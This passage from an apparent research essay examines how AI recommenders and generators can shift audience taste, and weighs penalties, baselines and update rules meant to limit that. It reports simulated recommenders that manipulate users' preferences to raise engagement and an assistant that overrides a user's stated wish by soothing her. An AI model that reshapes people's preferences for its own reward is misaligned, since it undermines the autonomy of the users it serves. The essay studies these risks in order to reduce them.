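The experts in these studies had considerable exposure to AI writing. Each made about 50 comparisons, all including an AI excerpt, whereas the rotating panel described earlier would retire people after five stories. Many also teach, so they read student work that may come from a chatbot. Exposure can help make an expert useful, since the readers who were best at detecting AI text in Russell and colleagues' study used AI a great deal. Replacing critics after a few generated stories would lose some of that knowledge and quickly use up a small pool of people.

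Poetry reviewers' standards have long been stable, which is somewhat reassuring, but those reviewers never faced a machine that could produce endless competent verse. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of their 28 experts after telling them which excerpts were AI-generated. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and chosen what was easier over what was new. The interviews focused on cases where AI had won, which probably made the reactions stronger, and didn't test whether the experts would judge differently afterwards.

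Some of the writers had already begun to value writing for its process or for the author's intention or lived experience, and one expected readers to want more fiction drawn openly from the author's own life. A blind panel can't reward intention or experience, because its members see only the text. Critics might instead start marking down polished, fluent prose because they associate it with AI. A generator rewarded by that panel would move away from its earlier style, and fluent human writers would also score lower. This would still be an induced preference shift, even though it went against the generator's style.

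## Penalising the preference shift a generator is estimated to cause

A developer can also reward the generator for how much people like its works now, minus a penalty for the estimated shift it causes in their preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, worked out how to do this for recommenders, which choose among existing items instead of making new ones. The hard part is estimating the shift, because nobody can observe what the same people would have liked if the system had treated them differently.

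### Learning how taste moves from past choices

In the 2022 model, a vector $u_t$ describes a person's preferences at step $t$ and a vector $x_t$ describes an item. Carroll and colleagues call the item's value to that person engagement and define it as the dot product of the two vectors, $\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^\top x_t$. At each step the recommender shows a list of items, called a slate, and the person picks one. The platform records the slates and the picks but does not observe $u_t$.

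The method infers preferences from picks by assuming that the chance of picking item $x$ from the slate is proportional to $e^{\beta_c x^\top u_t}$, where $\beta_c$ sets how consistently people choose what they like best. This choice rule extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. A neural network estimates a probability distribution over a person's current preferences from their past slates and picks. The choice rule turns that distribution into a prediction of the next pick, and training improves the prediction. The network is never given true preferences, but to predict picks well it has to track how preferences respond to slates.

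The developer can then try out a recommender that nobody has used yet:

1. The network estimates a person's present preferences from their history.
2. The new recommender chooses a slate.
3. The program draws a simulated pick, using the estimated preferences and the choice rule.
4. The slate and the pick join the history, and the program returns to step 1.

Averaging many such runs gives a forecast of the audience's taste under the new recommender. The penalty depends on a harder estimate of what a particular person would like by now if they had used a different recommender from the start. One network infers the person's initial preferences from their later picks, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed under the alternative recommender. These counterfactual estimates were somewhat less accurate than the forecasts.

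The preference estimates depend on the assumed choice rule. A listener may skip a song because they dislike it or because they are choosing carelessly, and the picks alone often can't show which. When Carroll and colleagues gave the network a moderately wrong rule, its estimates stayed nearly as good, but a worse rule reduced their accuracy more. The network also predicted picks less well under a wrong rule, so a developer can spot signs of a wrong rule without seeing anyone's preferences.

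### How the penalty becomes two extra scores

The penalty compares people's preferences with others that the developer regards as safe. If $\pi$ is the recommender's policy, $x_t^\pi$ is the item someone picks under it and $u_t^\pi$ is what they have come to like, the distance from the safe preferences is

$$D(u^\pi, u^{\text{safe}}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi - (x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

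Carroll and colleagues use two sets of safe preferences. One is the person's initial preferences, $u_0$. The other, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$, is the preferences the person would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random, and it stands in for the natural preference shift. Ideally, they would ask how a person's preferences would develop if that person could see and weigh all available content, but nobody can do that, so the data doesn't exist.

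Subtracting both distances from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and collecting the terms gives

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,\hat r_t(u_t^\pi) + \nu_1\,(x_t^\pi)^\top u_0 + \nu_2\,(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\right]$$

Carroll and colleagues set both weights to one third, so the three terms count equally. The penalised system is therefore scored against the person's preferences as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random recommendations. Suppose one story scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 on these measures, and another scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The first story scores higher on engagement, but the second has the higher total, 1.7 to 1.2.

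This distance registers a change in taste only if it affects how much people value the items they actually pick, so despite its name it doesn't measure how far taste has moved. A service could turn a reader from romance to horror while supplying only crime novels, and the penalty would be zero as long as the reader valued crime novels as much as before. If people like their picks less than their earlier selves would have, the distance is negative and the penalty becomes a bonus.

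### What happened in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They represented preferences and items as directions on a circle. Users' preferences started near 130°, but their choices were more consistent when their preferences were around 80° and much more consistent around 270°. Consistent users produce more engagement, so a recommender could gain by moving people to 270°. Users tended to adopt tastes they expected future recommendations to satisfy. With random recommendations, most drifted toward 80°, while the recommender trained for long-run engagement moved them toward 270°.

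The researchers generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 to train the user model and 2,500 to check it. They trained and scored these recommenders with full access to the simulated users so that errors in the user model would not affect the first comparison. The table shows totals per user, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Value of the picked items under | One step ahead, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | One step ahead, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
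|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

A value of zero means that an item is neither liked nor disliked. Without the penalty, long-horizon training got the most engagement from items that the users' original selves would have been indifferent to and their natural selves would have mildly disliked. When the penalty was added, values were positive on all three measures.

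The penalised system was trained to raise the sum, so the increase from 6.33 to 16.05 mostly confirms that the training worked. The fall in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%, is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call this fall slight, but a company that depends on engagement probably wouldn't.

The penalised recommender also suited people's initial preferences (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). This may be partly because two of the three sets of preferences it is scored against are not the user's current ones, and the only reported results weight all three equally. A smaller penalty might have reduced engagement less and followed current taste more closely.

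Even with the penalty, looking only one step ahead gave a much smaller benefit. This matters for generators because developers mostly reward them one work at a time. A single story hardly changes anyone's taste, so penalising each story could miss a shift that builds up over a hundred of them. To catch it, the developer would have to simulate months of reading and penalise the policy as a whole.

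We can learn little about real audiences from the size of these effects. The researchers deliberately designed simulated users so that manipulating them would be rewarded, and those users had to pick something from every slate, so they couldn't get bored and leave.

### When the user model has to be learned

A real developer would have to train the recommender on the learned user model, and would have only that model's estimate of how far users' tastes had shifted. Carroll and colleagues tested this too. The next table compares the scores that two long-horizon recommenders trained on the learned model achieved with the true simulated users against the scores the model estimated for them.

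| Value of the picked items under | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 6.40 | 6.49 | 5.48 | 5.78 |
| Initial preferences | −1.24 | −0.80 | 5.61 | 4.94 |
| Natural preferences | −1.83 | 1.48 | 4.43 | 4.41 |
| Sum | 3.36 | 7.17 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty still worked on the true users, though this time it reduced engagement by about 14%. The model correctly rated the penalised recommender above the manipulative one, but its largest error was on the manipulative one. It estimated that people's natural selves would have liked what that recommender supplied, with a score of 1.48, when they would have disliked it, with a score of −1.83. Anyone checking the recommender with this model would have badly underestimated the harm.

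Carroll and colleagues report that the estimates kept the recommenders in the right order, which is true of penalised against unpenalised systems but not of the two penalised long-horizon systems. The one trained on the true users had a true sum of 16.05 and an estimated sum of 14.87, while the one trained on the user model had a true sum of 15.52 and an estimated sum of 15.15. The user model's estimates apparently separated large shifts from small ones, but could not correctly rank two systems that were close.

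The training data suited this task better than most companies' data would. About 40% of the slates came from the random recommender that served as the baseline, so the network was trained on many examples of the conditions it had to simulate. A music service that has always personalised its playlists would have few such examples, but a developer could create some by randomising part of what people see. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations (2025)* describes a similar five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each, in which random groups saw more of one category, such as films in a particular language. The aim was to measure how recommendations affect what people watch, not to penalise changes in taste, but a user model could learn from such data.

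The penalty is the output of a learned model, so training strongly against it risks overoptimisation. This is mostly a problem for generators, because a recommender can exploit the model's errors only with the items in its catalogue. A generator can make new works, and training would favour any whose influence on taste the model underestimated.

### Two ways a baseline can backfire

Researchers studying side effects in robots and game-playing agents faced the same choice of baseline earlier. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalise an agent for how far the world has moved from a baseline state, and show that the obvious baselines reward bad behaviour.

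If the baseline is the starting state, the agent gains by preventing changes it didn't cause. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal without touching the dish, but it takes the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would count as a change from the starting state. A penalty based on initial preferences can likewise lock those preferences in. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude and don't want a system that tries to keep preferences from changing.

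Suppose the baseline is instead what would have happened if the agent had done nothing throughout. The customer can now eat. But suppose a vase is heading for the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The agent then puts the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline and the agent is penalised for as long as it stays intact. Similarly, a music service might introduce someone to opera, which they grow to love. They would never have come to like it without the service, so the service is penalised whenever it plays them any and has a reason to wean them off it.

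Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by asking at each step what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its last action, so the agent is penalised only once for each effect. To catch delayed effects, they run both versions forward with the agent doing nothing and compare the outcomes. Applied to taste, this would stop a service from undoing a change the listener is happy with. It would also stop counting past shifts, because once last year's songs have changed the audience's taste, this year's baseline starts from the changed taste.

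They also found that the choice of deviation measure matters as much as the choice of baseline. One of their measures penalises the agent for making states harder to reach, but not for making them easier to reach. A taste penalty could work the same way. It would apply when someone can no longer sit through a slow film, but not when someone learns to enjoy free jazz and still enjoys pop. Nobody seems to have tried this on taste, but it fits most people's idea of harm better than a penalty on every change.

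*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects (2021)* points out that doing nothing can also cause harm. If people would otherwise spend the evening on another company's compulsive feed, the tastes they would pick up there are a poor standard for judging a generator.

### What would replace a random recommender

A random recommender draws from an existing catalogue, but a generator has none, and showing people random pixels or words would reveal nothing about their taste. The developer therefore has to choose some other set of works and estimate how people's preferences would develop if they saw those instead of the generator's output.

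The choice of baseline can change the estimate a lot. In the two-style example, the audience likes A and B equally at first, and its taste moves halfway toward what it sees in each round, following the drift rule of Wei and colleagues. A tuned generator makes 80% of its work in style A, so the audience's weight on A rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The table shows the induced shift a developer would calculate with different baselines. The percentages are invented.

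| Baseline | Share of style A | Weight on A after one round | Calculated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous release of the generator | 76% | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| The same model before reward tuning | 65% | 0.575 | 0.075 |
| Catalogue of human work, evenly mixed | 50% | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Recent human work, leaning to B | 40% | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The previous release is the easiest baseline to obtain, but it is the worst one to use because every new version would look nearly harmless, even though ten shifts of 0.02 in the same direction would add up to 0.2.

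The untuned model is a more defensible baseline. Developers already keep a copy for the KL penalty, and the comparison isolates what the reward added. But if the tuned and untuned models both rely on the same stock phrases, readers will get used to those phrases either way, and the calculation will count that shift as natural. The baseline is therefore reasonable for a developer worried about reward training in particular, but poor for one worried about AI fiction in general.

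A catalogue of human work is closer to what Carroll and colleagues had in mind, and it would help detect a shift toward phrases that only models overuse. But somebody has to decide what goes into it. If every book has an equal chance of being drawn, the sample will consist largely of books hardly anyone reads, while weighting the draw by sales brings back the hits and whatever made them popular. The catalogue also goes stale unless newer books are added, and the novelists writing those may by now be imitating the generator.

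Calculating the shift against both the untuned model and the human catalogue probably makes sense. If the two estimates are roughly equal, the choice of baseline matters little. If they differ, the gap shows how much of the estimated shift comes from AI writing as such and how much from the reward. Unexposed groups could check either estimate, but consulting them takes too long to do during a training run.

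### Taking away the gain instead of charging for the change

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, uses a natural baseline without any penalty. The paper calls part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it. People's preferences are the main example. If $a$ is the action the agent is considering, $\bar a$ is a default action and $Z$ is the delicate part, an ordinary agent maximises $U(a, Z_a)$, where $Z_a$ is the course $Z$ takes after $a$. The path-specific agent maximises

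$$U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

Here $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course preferences would have taken under the default, so changing them can't raise the score.

The developer can set $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, by using a rule for how preferences tend to move on their own, or by holding preferences at their starting point. The last option gives the frozen preference model, so freezing a judge and estimating natural taste are two settings of one method. The natural term in the 2022 penalty is similar, but it scores the items people actually pick, and they pick with their changed preferences. A system could therefore still raise that term by changing what people choose.

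The paper tests the idea on a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The users become more interested in whatever they see. All three ways of filling in $Z_{\bar a}$ slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though simulating a trusted policy slowed it marginally more. Accuracy barely fell and training took less than 15% longer. This is a much smaller sacrifice than the engagement lost in the penalty experiments, although the simulations are too different for a direct comparison.

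But preferences kept drifting. A recommender that predicts people well shows them more of the topics they already like, which strengthens those preferences whether or not anyone benefits. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be stable enough for accidental effects to do little harm, because they already withstand many competing pressures. Musical taste seems less stable, since a few weeks of daily playlists made listeners more open to electronic music. A penalty can at least discourage accidental shifts, provided they are reflected in the value of the items.

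A service can measure the total effect of its songs by choosing at random who hears them. But when the interaction lasts more than one step, no experiment can isolate the part of the effect that didn't come from changing listeners' tastes. To estimate that part, the developer needs a simulation or extra assumptions.

### Scoring by natural preferences, forbidding influence, or giving every self a veto

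In their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, Carroll and colleagues turned these ideas into three objectives, using the same dynamic-reward model in which Bob might become a conspiracy theorist. Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is a policy of doing nothing.

Natural-shift reward scores each step by the preferences the person would probably have had at that point without the system:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_\theta P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(z_t)$$

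This fixes the simplest kind of lock-in. If listeners would have moved on from glossy pop by themselves, the score changes to match. But it doesn't reward helping people reach a taste they wouldn't have reached alone, and it can still favour influence. Derek would go on wanting to be a poet if left to himself, so his natural preferences are the same as his initial ones, and the system pushes him into a life he will hate.

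The constrained objective again scores policies by current preferences, but it allows only those that leave the whole distribution of possible preference paths exactly as it would be without the system. In all five of the paper's main examples, the best policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. In Bob's case, this is because the only alternative to leaving him alone is an action that changes him.

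A generator would be in a similar position if every song shifts taste a little. It could pass only if its songs happened to shift people's taste just as it would have shifted anyway. A developer would have to decide how much shift to tolerate, which is the same decision as choosing the weight of a penalty.

The third objective permits influence that is unambiguously desirable. Every version of the person that could come about must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction:

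$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total by the standards of $\theta$. Among the policies that pass, the developer takes one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

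Such agreement is rare in their examples. Natural Bob vetoes any policy that includes conspiracy content, even if his other self would enjoy it. Tired Diana vetoes the personal trainer. The rule selects inaction in four of the five main examples. The exception is odd because the rule lets the system make Charlie anxious enough to drink more water.

These examples offer only one or two alternatives to inaction, which makes deadlock likely, but a generator has far more options. Suppose a listener could end up loving either polished or rough recordings, and each self gives 5 to a song in its own style, −2 to a song in the other and 0 to silence. A generator that makes only polished songs fails, because the self that loves rough recordings would prefer silence. A mixture passes if between 29% and 71% of the songs are polished. If each self instead gave −8 to songs in the other style, only silence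 would pass.

That result depends on treating silence as the alternative. If the listener would otherwise play human-made songs that both selves rate at 3, no mixture of the original songs is good enough for both selves. The polished self would need at least 71% polished songs, and the rough self would accept at most 29%. Carroll and colleagues also had to choose an alternative in their clickbait example. They treated showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a simple recommender would show it by default, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

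### Tests on real people

No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a preference-shift penalty on real users or on a creative generator. The closest experiment with generators is probably the one by Gauthier and colleagues described earlier, which penalised a small language model for influencing its next reward model. That penalty protects the reward model from the generator's influence but doesn't protect the audience's taste.

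*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions (2026)* reports a large randomised experiment on a content moderation campaign meant to do social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and this effect lasted after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender had learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds accordingly. People who saw only the engagement figures might have concluded that users' tastes had changed. A test of a shift penalty would have to watch for the same problem, because the penalty would also alter what people see and do, and that behaviour would feed into the next round of training.

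Simulated audiences have improved since 2022 because language models can now play the users. In *SimUSER (2025)*, 50 such agents browsed a service that recommended only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they rated those genres higher and tended to rate very different genres lower. This resembles the effect of exposure on people, and a developer could use similar agents to test a penalty cheaply. But a language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to films, so the agents may be imitating how audiences are expected to react. The paper also calls for more validation on other data.

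A convincing trial would randomly assign listeners to two groups and give each group a version of the same generator for several months, one trained with the penalty and one without it. Both groups, and a third that had heard neither version, would then choose between the same pairs of unfamiliar songs. If the penalty works, the group that heard the penalised version should choose more like the third group than the other group does. The comparison doesn't use the user model that calculated the penalty, so it could also reveal that model's mistakes.

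## Deciding when the anchor should follow a change in taste

A developer who freezes an anchor will have to update it eventually. Carroll and colleagues doubt that the update would undo any lock-in that has built up, because if a system has kept people from changing a preference, they may state the same one again. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on what a client wanted at the start. If he approved of some unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot encourages them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A new survey may then find that he still approves.

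Updating the judge can do a lot of damage even when the survey behind the update is accurate, as the earlier example with two styles shows. A judge frozen at 0.55 to 0.45 in favour of style A left the audience at about 0.91 to 0.09 after 20 rounds. If the developer now refits the judge to that audience, it will reward the generator much more strongly for style A. The old judge multiplied A's odds against B by about 1.1 in each round, and the new one would multiply them by about 2.3. People who had never encountered the generator might still favour A by only 0.55 to 0.45.

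### When answers echo the generator

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) works out when a loop of this kind takes hold. In its model, one AI and $N-1$ people estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and combines them with the AI's estimate, and the AI learns from everybody's combined estimates. The AI gives each person's estimate a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the AI's estimate a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own.

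People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it earlier, so they count their own opinions again. Each trip around the loop multiplies this recycled evidence by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If the product is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a constant rate, so early errors outweigh everything people learn later and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. If the product is 1 or less, the group eventually finds the right answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to lock in an error, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each person's view less weight as a group grows.

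Taste has no correct value in this sense, so the nearest equivalent of a measurement is what people find they like from their own reading and listening. With that substitution, the model helps explain how anchors work. Freezing the judge stops it from learning from the audience, which makes $\lambda_1$ zero. Using unexposed raters makes $\lambda_2$ zero for everyone whose answers are used, because they have learned nothing from the generator. Either anchor breaks the loop, and refitting the judge on an exposed audience restores it.

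Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising all the agents' current opinions. On each of four topics, the opinions were spread out at first but ended up clustered near one extreme. However, the researchers instructed the agents to consult the authority and told them how much to trust it, and the agents never encountered new evidence. The tastes of listeners who keep hearing other music might shift less.

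The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year and measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the service switched to a new version of a model. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

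They call this early evidence and say they aren't sure why the drops happened. The evidence also concerns what people type to a chatbot, which may have little to do with which songs they like. The mathematical model gives developers a good reason not to refit an anchor on exposed people by default, but these data can't show how strong the loop is in art.

### Telling a change of taste from noise

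Some apparent changes in taste are only inconsistency. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Their main results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, and six of them came up twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. People changed their answers to a repeated pair about 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

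Even if all of that were noise, it would matter to anyone who surveys the same raters twice. A rater who gives their usual answer to a pair 80% of the time will answer it differently in the two surveys 32% of the time ($2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2$). A developer could therefore find nearly a third of the close choices reversed even though nobody's taste had changed.

Survey totals are more reliable than individual answers. If 60% of people really prefer style A and everyone chooses the wrong style by mistake 20% of the time, a large survey will show 56% in favour of A. Mistakes that are equally likely in both directions pull a majority toward 50% but can't turn it into a minority. If support for a style rises from 40% to 60%, more people probably do prefer it, but a fall from 60% to 56% may only mean that the raters were more tired.

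The changes in the kidney study weren't all random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and found that the models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. Some people gradually relied on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been getting tired, in which case a developer should ignore the change, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later answers are better. It was impossible to tell which from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

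The 6–20% figure shouldn't be applied to art. Unlike a hypothetical patient, a story changes for the reader once they know the ending, so repeating a pair of stories would measure the effect of rereading along with the noise. People also tend to feel that they should treat like cases alike when lives are at stake, but it isn't inconsistent to want a sad song one night and a cheerful one the next day. Two weeks is also too short to observe the slow changes in taste that make an anchor outdated.

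The method applies to art better than the number does. A developer can repeat a few pairs of short or forgettable works within one session to estimate how much raters' answers vary by chance, then check whether answers given months apart differ by more than that. Raters are probably less consistent on close choices in art too, and those are the choices a modern generator mostly needs. Most importantly, a list of choices won't show why someone's taste changed, however long the developer keeps collecting it.

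### Changes that would have happened anyway

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that even well-informed people's values can change through drift, deliberate effort or a transforming experience. A developer therefore can't always follow the latest answers on the assumption that people are only finding out what they had liked all along. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hold back legitimate ones, and that legitimacy depends on how a change came about. A developer who accepts this has to decide whether people came to prefer free jazz to pop in an acceptable way, not whether free jazz is better.

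The easiest criterion to measure is whether the change would have happened without the generator. The natural-shift rewards and penalties described earlier use this criterion, and a comparison between exposed and unexposed people can estimate it. But it is too lenient, because it accepts any change that the generator didn't cause. If record companies paid radio stations to play one style until listeners liked it, the change would count as natural.

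It also rejects welcome changes, such as the new love of opera in the penalty example. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) raises this objection to several of the methods that use a natural baseline. These methods can't distinguish users who like how a recommender has changed their taste from users who would object.

Wordsworth's view of original art strengthens the objection. In an essay supplementing the *Preface* to his *Poems* of 1815, he claimed that every great and original author has to create the taste by which people will enjoy him. If he was right, readers' existing preferences are the wrong test of original work, and a change in taste that wouldn't have happened without the author is a sign of success. The first criterion lets a poet create a taste but doesn't let a generator do so, because any taste a generator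 creates is by definition an induced preference shift.

Wordsworth had a personal interest in the claim, because critics had ridiculed his poems for years. The claim is also much easier to apply in hindsight. Bad poets are unpopular too, so a developer can't tell from low ratings whether a generator is ahead of its audience or just poor. Wordsworth also had to win over readers who could easily read someone else, which limited his influence. A generator that supplies most of a person's music might not face that limit.

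Still, a new taste does not seem illegitimate merely because of how it was produced. Wordsworth's own account suggests a better distinction. In a passage quoted in The Marginalian's *Wordsworth on Genius and the Creative Responsibility of Elevating Taste* (2018), he writes that the reader "cannot be carried like a dead weight" and that to create taste is "to call forth and bestow power". The reader has to make an effort and ends up able to appreciate more than before. A generator could in principle help someone do this, but it could also get them hooked on a style without any effort on their part, and the first criterion does not distinguish between the two.

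### What people want to like

A developer could instead follow a change if the person endorses it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish two kinds of preference that people might be asked about. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing to enjoy opera. A preference-change preference is about how one comes to have them. Someone might be happy to learn to love opera from a patient friend, but not from an app that keeps playing it when they try to sleep.

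Whether a person endorses a change in taste can depend on when the developer asks. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned that soothing people's worries about health satisfies them more than continuing to encourage them to eat well, so it soothes hers. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. She now endorses the change, though her earlier self might have been horrified by it.

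If people endorse a change in their taste afterwards, that is weak evidence on its own, since successful manipulation would also lead them to endorse it. Asking them beforehand avoids this problem, but people can't ask for a style they have never imagined. They can, however, say how adventurous they want a service to be and what sort of persuasion they would object to. A developer could record those answers before release and compare them with what people say a year later.

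Even an early, sincere meta-preference shouldn't always win. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak one shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. The film viewer who wanted to like slow, difficult films but came to dread them had a weak meta-preference. Asking what people would want after calm, fully informed reflection doesn't settle the matter either. Franklin and colleagues point out that some people feel their true preferences emerge at more emotional moments, so choosing calm reflection as the standard is itself a meta-preference. This seems especially relevant to music, which many people value for what it does to them when they aren't reflecting.

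### Learning to like something

The third criterion is whether the person came to the new taste through understanding or pressure. The philosopher Agnes Callard gives an account of how someone can deliberately acquire a value they don't yet hold. In an interview excerpted in Leiter Reports' *Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), she uses the example of taking a music appreciation class. The obvious reason to take it is the value of the music, but a person who already saw that value wouldn't need the class.

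In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), she answers that people can act on a reason they only partly grasp. They sense that the music has something good in it and that they are failing to appreciate it. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, calls this aspiration and distinguishes it from changes that serve values a person already has. She gave up vegetarianism on visits to relatives in Hungary because she already cared about being a good guest. But when she began a doctorate in classics, she was working toward a kind of appreciation she couldn't yet describe.

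Callard also separates both from changes that simply happen to people, such as gradually losing an accent while living abroad. The difference is whether the person changed because they saw a reason to. This gives a developer a reason to follow some changes that people would originally have rejected, which initial reward never allows.

Ammann's examples show how hard it can be to tell whether a generator has changed someone's taste legitimately. Daniel finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens closely until he loves it. Elsa comes to love jazz after joining a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, although both end up loving jazz. Finley's recommender keeps showing videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Ammann doesn't think this change is clearly legitimate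 or clearly illegitimate, because Finley was freer than Elsa but did less than Daniel to direct it. Most listeners to a music generator would probably be in Finley's position.

Tastes can change under pressure even when no one is trying to persuade. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls this an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, its satisfaction doesn't justify keeping them out of reach. Likewise, if a music service plays almost nothing but polished pop, its listeners may stop wanting rough recordings and truthfully say they don't miss them.

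Elster distinguishes sour grapes from character planning, in which people shrink their desires on purpose. *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992) argues that, of the two, only planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. They also differ in whether the person is aware of what is changing the preference. Franklin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that unconscious influence interferes with people's autonomy, because they can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference.

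A strict version of this criterion would disqualify much of ordinary taste. People who grew up with their parents' records didn't reason their way into liking them, and few could explain how they came to like them. A good explanation doesn't prove understanding either, since people can learn to talk about a style they merely got used to. It is probably better to treat understanding as a matter of degree and look for signs of it in what people do.

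Someone who understands a style should be able to tell good examples from bad ones, and the Leeds experiment with Kinkade's paintings suggests that repeated exposure can help people do this. A real change in taste should also last through a month without the generator. If people only adjusted to a narrow supply, they may return to their old favourites once those are easy to find again. These tests cost more than a survey, but they don't rely entirely on what an influenced person says.

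### Four ways to update the anchor

Few developers could run such tests on every change, so most would need a routine rule. The simplest is a fixed schedule, such as discarding the old comparisons every two years and refitting the judge on new ones from the current audience. Fixing the date stops the developer from choosing a moment when an update would favour the generator. But the right interval depends on the art form, since a judge of poetry may remain usable far longer than a judge of chart hits.

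Another rule keeps the old comparisons but counts them less as they age. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. At time $T$, they fit the scores by minimising

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(a_i) - r(a_i')\big)$$

where someone preferred $a_i$ to $a_i'$ at time $t_i$, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a Bradley–Terry probability. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a comparison about 14 steps older than the newest counts half as much. Son and colleagues use the same weights to train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model.

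Tests of the weighted method simulated changes in preferences. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about global issues moved gradually from those of people in the US to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Ordinary training matched the final preferences about 55% of the time, and the weighted method matched them more than 60% of the time. The weighted method did up to 20 points better than ordinary training when preferences changed suddenly and late, and just as well when they didn't change. However, every test counted the newest preferences as correct, regardless of whether people had come by them legitimately.

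The theory behind the method has an awkward consequence for an anchor. Son and colleagues' recommended discount factor is

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

where $B_T$ is an upper limit on how far preferences move over $T$ steps, and $d$ is the number of features used to describe the works. Suppose this gives 0.95. If preferences then move four times as fast, it gives 0.90, and a comparison loses half its weight in about seven steps instead of 14. A generator that changes taste quickly would therefore lead the developer to forget people's earlier taste more quickly.

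The other two rules use people who haven't had contact with the generator. Under the first, the developer refits the judge on unexposed raters alone. Under the second, the shared-shift rule, the developer keeps surveying the whole audience but accepts a shift only as far as unexposed people have moved in the same direction.

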